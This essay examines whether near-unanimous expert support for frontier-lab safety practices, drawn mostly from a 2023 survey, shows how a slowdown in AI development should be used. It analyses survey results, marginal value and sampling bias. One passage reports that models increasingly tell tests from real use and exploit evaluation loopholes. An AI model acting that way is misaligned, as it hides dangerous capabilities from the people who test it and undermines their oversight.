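# What expert agreement on frontier AI safety practices shows about the value of a slowdown

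## How expert agreement could show what a slowdown is good for

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions in many fields instead of performing a single task. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the standard examples. Researchers have surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance about what these labs ought to do to keep their models from causing severe harm, and on some practices the specialists hardly disagree at all. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, found for instance that 98 percent of their respondents wanted labs to test models for dangerous capabilities. (They write "AGI labs", for organisations whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive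 tasks. They count Microsoft and Meta too, because those companies do similar research.)

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that earlier proposals of this kind faced the question of what to do with the extra time. He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023 and that there is one now. The surveys seem to point to another answer, which is to spend the time on the practices that nearly every expert already endorses. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on what a delay would be for. But expert agreement that labs should adopt these practices is only the first of several steps in showing that more time to adopt them would be valuable, and it is the only step the surveys directly address.

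### Forms of slowdown

Here, a slowdown means any delay in training or releasing more capable models, by one lab or many, that leaves more calendar time before a given capability arrives. The benefits of the delay depend greatly on where in the process it falls.

The mildest form of slowdown is a delayed release, in which a lab finishes a model but keeps it from the public for a while. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, argued in reply to Amodei that research is unlikely to slow but companies can realistically withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A delayed release gives the lab time to build safeguards against misuse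 by customers. It does much less about dangers inside the lab, where the finished model already exists and a thief could copy it.

A lab can also delay training. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay Tech Trenches also describes. Carlsmith, in *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes two situations in which a lab might do this alone. A lab that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its advantage to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A lab without such an advantage can "drop out of the race", slowing down even though others will overtake it, but the remaining labs will still pose whatever risk worried it.

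Coordinated limits are meant to deal with that problem by having several labs or governments slow down together under an agreement, a law or an international body. Amodei's plan moves toward this, with common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors.

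The terms used for a slowdown cause some confusion. Amodei wants to slow down but calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and he describes "pacing" as taking adequate time to make models safe while training continues. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by the writer Daniel Eth, for whom a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. A commenter on *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a "one-year pause" as any arrangement that devotes a year's worth of a company's resources to safety. This covers both a full stop for a year and two years in which half the computing power and half the researchers work on safety. The definition makes plans easier to compare, but it combines time with the resources a lab spends during it, and the argument from expert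 agreement has to keep these separate.

### The work a slowdown could make room for

Amodei lists operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing as uses for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic gave better security as one of its reasons for delaying its training run, and the surveys also ask about security. Four kinds of work are therefore worth defining.

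Security keeps outsiders, disloyal staff and the models themselves from taking or misusing a lab's assets. The most valuable of these are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model.

Testing is used to find out what a model can do and how it fails. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon; red-teaming, in which people or systems attack a model or an organisation to find its weaknesses; and third-party audits, in which an independent body assesses the model or the lab's practices.

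Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowdowns, defines it this way, and the definition is close to common usage.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Developers can watch a model's behaviour without knowing what produces it. An earlier essay by Amodei compares the goal of interpretability to a highly precise MRI that would reveal the model's inner workings.

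A lab can pay to get some of this work done fairly quickly. Other parts are research whose results nobody can schedule, so a month of delay would probably be worth more to some parts than to others.

### The inference in four steps

Written out, the argument from expert agreement to a good use of time looks like this, with X standing for any practice on the list:

1. Experts agree that labs should do X.
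2. Doing X reduces the risk.
3. Calendar time holds X back, and not only money, staff, access or will.
4. The gain from extra time holds under rival views of AI risk.

If all four are true of a practice, it is a robustly valuable use of time, meaning that an extra month spent on it has positive value on every serious view of AI risk under discussion.

The first step can fail if the respondents are unrepresentative of the people whose judgment matters, or if X is so broad that those who endorse it have different things in mind. One expert may picture a dangerous-capability evaluation as a standard set of questions, while another pictures months of work with outside biologists. The step can also fail because of how the survey is worded. Schuett and colleagues asked what labs "should do", and a respondent can say yes to every item without considering which one deserves the next month of effort.

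Experts can be unanimous about a practice that works badly, which would break step two. Testing is the main concern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. If that problem gets worse, more rounds of the same tests will reduce risk by less than the experts hoped. They could even raise it if a clean result leads a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Testing can still be a good idea, but a vote for it is weak evidence about the effect of the tests labs can actually run.

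I think people who discuss slowing down assume step three too easily, because a practice can lack more than calendar time.

A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, needs a budget, and an outside audit needs the lab's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and by the end of November Amodei had written that the work with them had begun. That practice had mainly lacked the company's consent. Bengio and colleagues note that most initiatives for managing AI risk are still voluntary, so companies' unwillingness may well be what holds back many practices, and six more months would not change that.

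Extra time may also do little good if researchers have nothing useful to study. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Schuett and colleagues ran their survey in April and May of that year, so on Amodei's account the experts gave their near-unanimous answers when extra time would have produced very little alignment research. Readers may doubt his account, since he runs a company that spent those years building stronger models, but it shows how step one can hold when step three does not.

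Some work takes time that money cannot fully replace, because researchers often cannot design the next experiment until they have seen the result of the last one. The supply of computing power also grows with time. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves far more for safety research. Slowing a faster field also helps a slower one catch up. Amodei makes this point about interpretability, which he says lags behind AI as a whole.

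Step four is to check whether the gain holds under different worldviews. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* offers some encouraging evidence. In it, two groups with sharply opposed expectations looked for points of agreement. One group, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The other regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did. Both groups support research on alignment and interpretability and want independent auditors to evaluate frontier models regularly.

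The two sides disagree about how much alignment work matters. The normal-technology side thinks alignment is helpful but expects other ways of controlling AI systems to help manage the effects of deployment. The AI 2027 side expects those other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment extremely important. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues at length against the idea that control without alignment is enough. None of the eleven points in the joint essay is a call to slow down. The essay records agreement about practices, and readers cannot infer from it what either side would give up for an extra month.

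Even people who want a slowdown disagree about what a short one could achieve. Amodei believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years and probably an international agreement. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. These disagreements matter to step four because alignment research may not progress smoothly. If it pays off only once it is nearly complete, someone who thinks it is the most important work in the world could still put a low value on six months of it.

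### Total value and marginal value

Most of the trouble in the third step comes from confusing a practice's total value with its marginal value of time. The total value is the difference between having the practice and not having it. The marginal value of time is the extra risk reduction that one more month of delay brings through the practice. A lock on the door of a data centre has a high total value, but once it is installed, another month adds nothing to that value. When experts say that labs should adopt a practice, they are judging its total value, whereas the case for a slowdown depends on its marginal value of time.

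Gan gives the marginal question an exact form. In his model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. Waiting has a price, though, because the current system stays in use and might itself cause a catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control. The net value of a month's pause is therefore

(protection gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still.

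Danger here means cumulative hazard, a sum of monthly risks; a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual rate removes a fraction of roughly 0.086 of the hazard ahead, while a month's pause adds about 0.002 to the hazard. The net value of pausing for that month is therefore 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This value shrinks as development proceeds, because the system in use grows more dangerous and less of the path remains for research to make safer, and it is negative by about month 16 of an 18-month path. If research produces nothing, a pause is harmful from the first day.

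In the same model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on what the lab does during it. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power. If the lab instead moves computing power from capability research to safety research, the probability falls to 15 percent. These numbers rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and Gan says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. I would use them only to see how the quantities relate to each other.

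### A condition for robust value

The same idea can cover many practices and many views of the risk. Let r_i(w) be the reduction in risk that one unit of practice i brings if worldview w is correct, and let g_i be the number of units that a month of delay adds. A unit might be one more hardened data centre or one more completed study. The marginal value of time for the practice is then

m_i(w) = r_i(w) × g_i

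and practice i is robust if the smallest m_i(w), taken over all the worldviews under discussion, is above zero.

Step two of the inference concerns r_i(w), step three concerns g_i, and step four requires their product to stay positive across worldviews. If either factor is zero, a slowdown gains nothing through that practice, however many experts endorse it. The formula simplifies by treating g_i as the same for every worldview, though people with different worldviews may also disagree about how much work a month would yield.

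This example illustrates the condition with invented numbers. Suppose all labs delay by six months and two worldviews are equally likely. Under view A, the danger comes from people who steal or misuse models, and safeguards outside the model are enough to contain it. Under view B, models may also pursue goals nobody intended, so developers badly need to understand how they work internally. The table gives the risk reduction that the whole six months would add, in arbitrary units.

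| Practice | Gain under view A | Gain under view B | Smallest gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security build | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The bug bounty scores zero, though its total value may be large, because a lab with money can set it up in a month that it would have had anyway. The example ignores that a real bounty might collect more reports the longer it ran. Only the security build meets the condition, because it takes time and helps under both views. Dividing its gain by six gives a marginal value of a third of a unit per month, whichever view is correct.

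Yet interpretability has the higher expected gain, 2.5 against 2. Someone who could choose only one of the two practices and wanted the largest average reduction in risk would pick interpretability, even though it is the disputed one. This result depends on the probability p that view B is correct. Interpretability has an expected gain of 5p, which exceeds 2 whenever p is above 40 percent. Choosing for robustness gives a use of time that nobody in the discussion has reason to call worthless, but it may not be the best use.

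Under this condition, a single worldview is also enough to stop an option from counting as robust. If a third view were included on which stolen weights do no harm, the security build would no longer be robust, although nothing about security would have changed. The result therefore depends heavily on which views count as serious. The two sides in the Asterisk essay are a less severe test than views A and B, because both sides favour interpretability research.

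A robust use of time doesn't necessarily make a delay worthwhile. If the same six months added 3 units of risk under view A, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead, the security build's 2-unit benefit would not offset the added risk. Carlsmith favours building the capacity to slow down, but he lists several ways restraint could do net harm, including by concentrating power and ceding ground to authoritarian states.

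Labs would seldom face the either/or choice in the table, because the engineers who harden a data centre are mostly not the people who do interpretability research. If both groups could work through the same six months without interfering with each other, the combined gain would be 2 under view A and 7 under view B. If the two kinds of work competed for the same computing power, budget or management attention, labs would have to choose between them.

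## The 2023 survey of fifty safety practices

Most of the evidence for the first step of the inference, that experts agree labs should adopt a practice, comes from one survey. The Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research organisation, ran it in the spring of 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Schuett and colleagues wanted to learn which safety practices already had broad support, so that companies, standards bodies and regulators could build on them. They did not compare ways to spend extra time, and none of their 50 statements proposed a general slowdown.

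*New Survey*, a June 2023 summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the survey's best-known result, "overwhelming expert support" for five practices: risk assessment before deployment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits, red-teaming and restrictions on how people may use a model. Four of the five are ways of assessing a model. None is a security measure, so the claim that experts also agree about security needs support from other items in the survey.

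### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a response rate of 55.4 percent. They picked sectors (labs, academia, civil society and a residual group that included government), then organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation. They also added some individuals who belonged to none of those organisations. The sample was purposive, meaning they chose people for their expertise instead of drawing them at random. They judged expertise by people's publications and roles, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

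Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49 percent) worked at a frontier lab. The paper gives the share as 43.9 percent because it divides by the number of sector answers, which was 57 because respondents could name more than one sector. Of those answers, 13 were academia, 13 were think tanks and nonprofits, and none were government.

Thirty-three respondents let the team publish their names. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. Eleven of the 33 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, though OpenAI staff may be among the 18 anonymous respondents.

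The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, later had two evaluators assess the paper. Both rated it highly, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025). However, *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* also records concerns that the sample was safety-minded and the wording abstract.

### What respondents had to judge

Nearly every statement began "AGI labs should" and then named a practice. Respondents could strongly disagree (-2), somewhat disagree (-1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) or strongly agree (2), or they could answer "I don't know". They had to respond to 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. (The published list marks only 19 as optional. The statement that labs should have a chief risk officer, which drew 38 answers, appears to be the twentieth.)

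The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and people responded to about 45 statements on average. That leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement, and less after subtracting the time they spent reading definitions and answering questions about themselves. This is enough time for someone who works in the field to recognise a familiar proposal and say whether they like it, but hardly enough to estimate what it would cost or how long it would take.

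Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from practices that individual labs already followed or had announced, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Much of the list was therefore familiar to the people rating it, and some of it described what their own employers already did. Schuett and colleagues reported that red-teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that all three were working on dangerous-capability evaluations. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to check the model for abilities such as persuasion and long-range planning. Audits were less established. OpenAI had said it planned to commission them, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from the other two labs.

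When a lab already follows a practice, a vote that it should do so may only be a vote to continue. Such a vote is still useful to a regulator who wants to make the practice compulsory, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of an extra month.

### The results

Agreement was broad across the whole list. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement (total agreement), and only 4.5 percent of the 2,285 responses expressed disagreement. The average answer on the scale from -2 to 2, called mean agreement (M), was 1.39 across all statements.

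The paper uses the figure of 98 percent in two ways. Of the 50 statements, 49 (98 percent) won majority support. The exception was a proposal that labs notify one another before deploying powerful models, which 16 of 38 respondents supported. Separately, 50 of 51 respondents (98 percent) agreed with each of seven statements at the top of the list.

The table below gives the results for 15 statements about testing, security and the pace of development. The percentages include people who answered "I don't know", but M excludes them. Text in quotation marks is the survey's wording.

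| Practice | What "AGI labs should" do | Strongly agree | Total agreement | Don't know | M | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | | | | | | |
| Risk assessment before deployment | "take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models" | 92.2% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities" | 86.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.88 | 51 |
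| Third-party audits | "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | 84.3% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Red-teaming | "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | 82.4% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.76 | 51 |
| Evaluations after deployment | "continually evaluate models for dangerous capabilities after deployment" | 78.4% | 97.3% | 0% | 1.73 | 37 |
| Bug bounties | pay people "for reporting unknown vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities" | 54.9% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 1.50 | 51 |
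| **Security** | | | | | | |
| Incident response plan | "have a plan for how they respond to security incidents" | 79.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 1.74 | 39 |
| Protection against espionage | "take adequate measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage" | 71.1% | 97.4% | 0% | 1.63 | 38 |
| Intelligence-grade security | have security "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies" | 58.8% | 88.2% | 2.0% | 1.40 | 51 |
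| Security standards | "comply with information security standards" | 60.8% | 78.4% | 13.7% | 1.48 | 51 |
| Tracking model weights | have a system "to track all copies of the weights" | 46.2% | 76.9% | 7.7% | 1.31 | 39 |
| **Pace** | | | | | | |
| Pausing | "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" | 74.5% | 92.2% | 0% | 1.61 | 51 |
| Staged deployment | "deploy powerful models in stages" | 49.0% | 92.2% | 0% | 1.33 | 51 |
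| Gradual scaling | "only gradually increase the amount of compute used for their largest training runs" | 39.2% | 80.4% | 3.9% | 1.16 | 51 |
| Avoiding capability jumps | "not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models" | 21.6% | 56.8% | 10.8% | 0.64 | 37 |

### Testing

All but one respondent agreed with each of the practices in the first four rows. The remaining response was "neutral" for risk assessment, "don't know" for dangerous-capability evaluations, "somewhat disagree" for audits, and "strongly disagree" for red-teaming. Most of the support was strong. Red-teaming had the lowest mean of the four, and 42 people still strongly agreed with it.

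The wording probably made agreement easier. The statement about evaluations gave "misuse potential, ability to manipulate, and power-seeking behavior" as examples of what to test for, so respondents could agree whether they worried mainly about criminals using a model or about the model pursuing its own goals.

Support was lower for some practices that let outsiders examine a model. Total agreement was 84.3 percent for giving independent researchers access to deployed models, but only 59.0 percent for letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before deployment, with another 17.9 percent answering that they didn't know. Support was also lower for assessing risks before a lab uses a model internally, for example to write code, although testing only before release leaves the dangers of internal use unchecked. Of the 36 people who answered, 77.8 percent agreed that labs should treat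 such use much like a public release, and the mean score (M) was just 0.97.

In the survey, 94.1 percent of respondents also agreed that labs should subject more capable models to more external scrutiny. Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear what this would mean in practice, and mention larger red teams, combinations of methods and "more time for investigations" as possibilities. Only the last directly requires a longer schedule. A lab could enlarge a red team without moving a release date, and respondents did not have to say which possibility they had in mind.

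### Security

Expert agreement on security practices varies by 20 percentage points. Incident response plans and protection against espionage each had 97.4 percent agreement, with one dissenter.

About a quarter of the sample, mostly people outside the labs, skipped the optional questions behind those two figures. At least 22 of the 38 people who answered the espionage question were lab staff, so lab employees made up a larger share of that group than of the full sample.

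Both statements also leave labs a lot of freedom. A plan for responding to a cyberattack may be a short document or a well-rehearsed procedure, and readers can decide for themselves which measures against espionage are "adequate." The statement about intelligence-grade security is much more demanding. Under it, a lab's security should be proportional to its models' capabilities and eventually reach a level such as being able to defend against nation states. Total agreement was 88.2 percent, with three people opposed. That is still very high for such a demanding goal, although the word "eventually" leaves open when labs should reach it.

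Security standards had the lowest agreement of the four main security items, at 78.4 percent, but this seems to reflect unfamiliarity more than opposition. The statement named two technical standards as examples, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and seven people answered that they didn't know. The authors think the examples may have been too specific. Among the 44 respondents who gave an opinion, 91 percent agreed, about the same as for intelligence-grade security. Still, three people strongly disagreed with complying with standards, more than for any other statement in the survey.

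Several other items concern protecting a lab's models. Of 38 respondents, 92.1 percent agreed that labs should share information about threats and security incidents with one another, and none disagreed. Agreement was 84.2 percent for requiring two people to approve critical decisions and 80.4 percent for containing dangerous models, for instance on computers cut off from outside networks. For tracking every copy of a model's weights, 76.9 percent agreed and 12.8 percent were neutral. The neutral share is a little surprising, since a lab that loses track of its weights will find it hard to protect them.

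### Pace

Pausing is the item closest to a slowdown, and 47 of the 51 respondents supported it. But the item applies only
 when a lab has detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone can support it while believing that no such capability is near, or that present tests would almost never justify stopping. The proposal to delay to gain time for safety work would apply earlier, before anyone has found such a danger.

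Schuett and colleagues did not specify what level of danger should trigger a pause, and they list the feasibility of coordinated pausing as an open question. They also did not specify when labs should adopt any of the practices. They acknowledge that some respondents may have read a statement as referring to the present or the next year or two, others to three to five years ahead, and others to the approach of AGI. Respondents who supported pausing could therefore have wanted labs to be ready immediately or have been thinking about a fairly distant emergency.

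Gradual scaling is closer to what people now call pacing. It limits how fast labs increase the computing power behind their largest models, whether or not anyone has found a danger. In total, 80.4 percent of respondents agreed with it, but only 39.2 percent strongly agreed, about half the share who strongly agreed with pausing. The statement does not give a rate, so a lab could double its computing power every year and call that gradual.

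Only 21 of the 37 people who answered (56.8 percent) agreed that labs should avoid deploying models that are much more capable than any existing model. Six disagreed, six were neutral and four didn't know. The 16.2 percent who disagreed were the highest share for any item. The statement restricts only deployment, so a lab could comply with it and still train the more capable model.

Experts were nearly unanimous about finding out whether a model is dangerous, somewhat less so about stopping if it is, and divided about holding back a model simply because it is a large advance. This may be because people find it easier to endorse gathering information than accepting a limit. The evidence for that explanation is modest, since it comes from a handful of differently worded statements and nobody asked respondents for their reasons. Staged deployment also fits the explanation imperfectly, because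 releasing a model to a few users first and widening access later restricts a lab to some degree, yet it had the same 92.2 percent agreement as pausing.

Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were not on the list. None of these was a slowdown for a set period. The closest suggestions were that labs should consider caps on model size, evaluate models during training and be ready to stop a run that looks risky, and keep open a way to turn from AGI to narrower systems if AGI cannot be made safe. Two people suggested merge-and-assist clauses, under which a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead.

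### Alignment and interpretability

The survey provides less evidence about research than about testing. Two of its statements deal with alignment. 96.1 percent of respondents agreed that labs should "implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques". The same share agreed, and nobody disagreed, that a significant fraction of a lab's employees should work on safety and alignment rather than on making models more capable.

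Neither statement measures how much experts value more time for research. The one about techniques is that labs should use the best methods available, which they could do while moving at full speed. The one about employees concerns how a lab divides its staff. A lab that moved a hundred people from capability work to alignment would satisfy the respondents without deliberately delaying anything, though its models might then improve more slowly.

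Interpretability does not appear in any of the 50 statements. It comes up once in the respondents' own suggestions, as a proposal for mandatory interpretability standards. The argument that a slowdown is justified by the need to understand what happens inside models therefore needs evidence from outside this survey.

### Lab staff and everyone else

The agreement would be more convincing if lab employees and outsiders gave the same answers, because the two groups have different interests. Schuett and colleagues published separate means for 25 lab employees and 22 respondents from academia and civil society. The table below shows some of these means.

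| Practice | Lab staff (M) | Others (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Third-party audits | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Red-teaming | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Pausing | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Intelligence-grade security | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Gradual scaling | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Scrutiny by other labs | 1.22 | 0.25 |
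| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Lab staff and outsiders had practically identical views on testing. Lab staff were less enthusiastic about pausing, strict security and telling governments before deploying a model. They were more favourable than outsiders to scrutiny by other labs and to avoiding capability jumps, so they did not resist every restriction.

None of these differences on individual items was statistically significant, but the one on pausing still deserves attention. Among the 22 outsiders, a mean of 1.91 with the published standard error of 0.06 is possible only if 20 people strongly agreed and two somewhat agreed, so neither of the two respondents who opposed pausing was in this group. The gap of 0.55 between the groups is about two and a half times its own standard error, which would usually count as significant if pausing were the only statement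 in the survey. With 50 statements, a gap that large on at least one of them would not be surprising. The analysis therefore used a correction that lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value to 0.05 divided by the number of tests, or 0.001 for 50 tests, and no item met it.

The gap of 0.31 on intelligence-grade security is only slightly larger than its standard error. It could easily be chance.

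When the authors combined all the statements, lab staff did agree significantly more than respondents from civil society or academia. Mean agreement was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and the difference between the last two was not significant. The authors infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

The paper's own tables make this hard to accept. The 50 published item means average 1.45 for academia, slightly above the 1.42 for lab staff, and 1.34 for civil society. The ranking also depends on which statements one includes. On the 30 compulsory statements, lab staff average 1.42 and the combined group of outsiders 1.53. On the 20 optional ones, lab staff average 1.43 and outsiders 1.19.

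There is also a problem with the survey's statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test. It pairs each answer from one group with each answer from the other and counts how often one group's answer is higher, so U cannot exceed the number of pairs. With one score per person, 25 lab employees and 13 academics form 325 pairs, but the reported U is 325,295. The test must have treated every rating as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is because ratings by the same person tend to be similar. The U reported for lab staff and civil society, 1,106,715, cannot be right for groups of the stated size, because 25 lab employees and 13 people from civil society would form only 812,500 pairs even if they had all rated all 50 statements.

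None of this affects the agreement on testing, which is visible in the raw counts. But it does mean that the survey isn't good evidence that lab insiders are more supportive of safety practices in general. They appear less supportive of pausing, the measure most relevant to a slowdown.

Schuett and colleagues also looked for camps among the respondents, using a method that groups people with similar answers, gender and sector. They found four poorly separated clusters. The lack of clear camps might mean that the agreement crosses ideological lines, though they note that the small sample could also explain it. They did not ask respondents how dangerous they think AI is or when they expect AGI, so the data cannot show whether people with opposed views of the risk gave the same answers, as the fourth step of the inference requires.

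### What stood in the way

While the survey was open, Schuett and colleagues held a one-hour workshop for the same invitees. They asked the 21 attendees what blocked the creation of best practices, and they list 11 of the answers. Two concern time fairly directly: the field moves fast, and refining a practice takes repeated attempts. Others concern missing knowledge, such as good criteria for judging audits and dangerous-capability evaluations.

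The participants also described obstacles that time alone would not remove. Labs that cooperate on safety might violate antitrust law, and a lab that documents a risk may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. A lab may also fear that a less responsible rival will get ahead, or be willing to give up profit for safety only if the other labs do the same.

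## How much evidence near-unanimity provides

When 50 of 51 specialists agree that frontier labs should commission outside red teams, the obvious explanation is that red-teaming works and specialists know it. Other possible explanations are that the survey team invited people who were likely to say yes, that the statement was hard to reject, or that the respondents picked up the view from one another. How much the agreement proves depends on how far these other explanations can be ruled out.

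### The people invited

Schuett and colleagues had no register of AI governance experts to draw from, so they decided themselves who counted as a leading expert. They write that their list was probably biased toward people they knew. One respondent, Robert Trager, listed his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI, the researchers' own organisation. The people who responded may also have differed from those who didn't.

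Choosing experts in this way is normal. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which surveyed practitioners about how to audit AI systems, gives the usual reason, which is that nobody can make a complete list of a specialised population to sample from at random. However, the researchers recruited for that survey through GitHub and LinkedIn, where they could reach people outside their own circle.

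A pollster would start by asking how far chance could explain the result. If the 51 respondents were a random sample from a large population of experts, the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, would give the range

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 50/51, n is 51 and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is about 90 to 99.7 percent. (The simpler formula in introductory textbooks breaks down this close to unanimity and gives an upper limit of almost 102 percent.) So 51 answers are enough to make it very unlikely that the luck of a random draw turned a contested practice into a near-unanimous one. But there was no random draw. If the team's acquaintances like red-teaming more than other experts do, the true figure could lie well below 90 percent, and the formula would give no warning of it.

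Of the 92 people invited, 41 did not answer. If none of them supported testing models before release, support among all invitees would still be a majority, at 50 out of 92, or 54 percent. If all of them did, it would be 99 percent. The low figure is hardly believable, since it requires every non-respondent to withhold support from such a mild practice. Overall support would drop below 90 percent only if fewer than about 80 percent of the non-respondents agreed.

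That guarantee does not cover every item on the list. The 45 people who supported intelligence-grade security make up 49 percent of the invitees, and the 37 who supported protection against espionage, an optional item, make up 40 percent. Most invitees may well favour both measures, but concluding that they do requires an assumption about the people who gave no answer.

These calculations don't cover experts the team did not invite. Schuett and colleagues strongly favored people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they suggest that later surveys add safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. People in those industries have long experience with audits and incident reports, including how they fail. In early 2023, AI governance specialists could know many of the listed practices only as proposals or from a few early trials.

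The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) calls the survey useful for policy but warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote the evaluator as saying that this problem is particularly important because over 40 percent of respondents worked at labs. But it is not clear that lab staff pushed the figures up. They may care about safety more than most people, but they also work for the companies that strict rules would constrain. If anything, they were less supportive of pausing than respondents from outside the labs.

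### The statements

The second evaluator worried more about how Schuett and colleagues had chosen the 50 practices. Some of the practices came from the labs, so lab staff may just have been approving their own work. The evaluator suggested an explicit rule for which practices to include. This evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest, which Pacchiardi and Reinstein disclose.

The results give this objection some support. Nearly all respondents (98 percent) agreed that labs should monitor deployed systems, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. Fewer agreed that labs should have a board risk committee (81 percent) or a chief risk officer (79 percent), and the labs did not seem to have either. But 94 percent agreed that labs should assess risks before training a powerful model, and Schuett and colleagues found no public information that any lab did so. Respondents from outside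 the labs, who had no employer's practices to defend, also supported red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations as strongly as lab staff did. Familiarity probably explains some of the agreement, but lab staff's approval of their own employers' practices probably explains little of it.

The statements' abstract wording is a bigger problem, as Schuett and colleagues largely concede. They suspect respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. They still call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because labs, regulators and standards bodies can start from broadly supported practices and make them concrete later.

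This is a fair defence for their own purpose. A committee deciding whether to draft an auditing standard needs to know whether people want audits, and it can argue about the details later. But an argument about extra time depends on those details. A respondent who pictured a two-week audit and one who pictured a six-month investigation could both tick "strongly agree", but only the second would have any use for a long delay. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice remain open.

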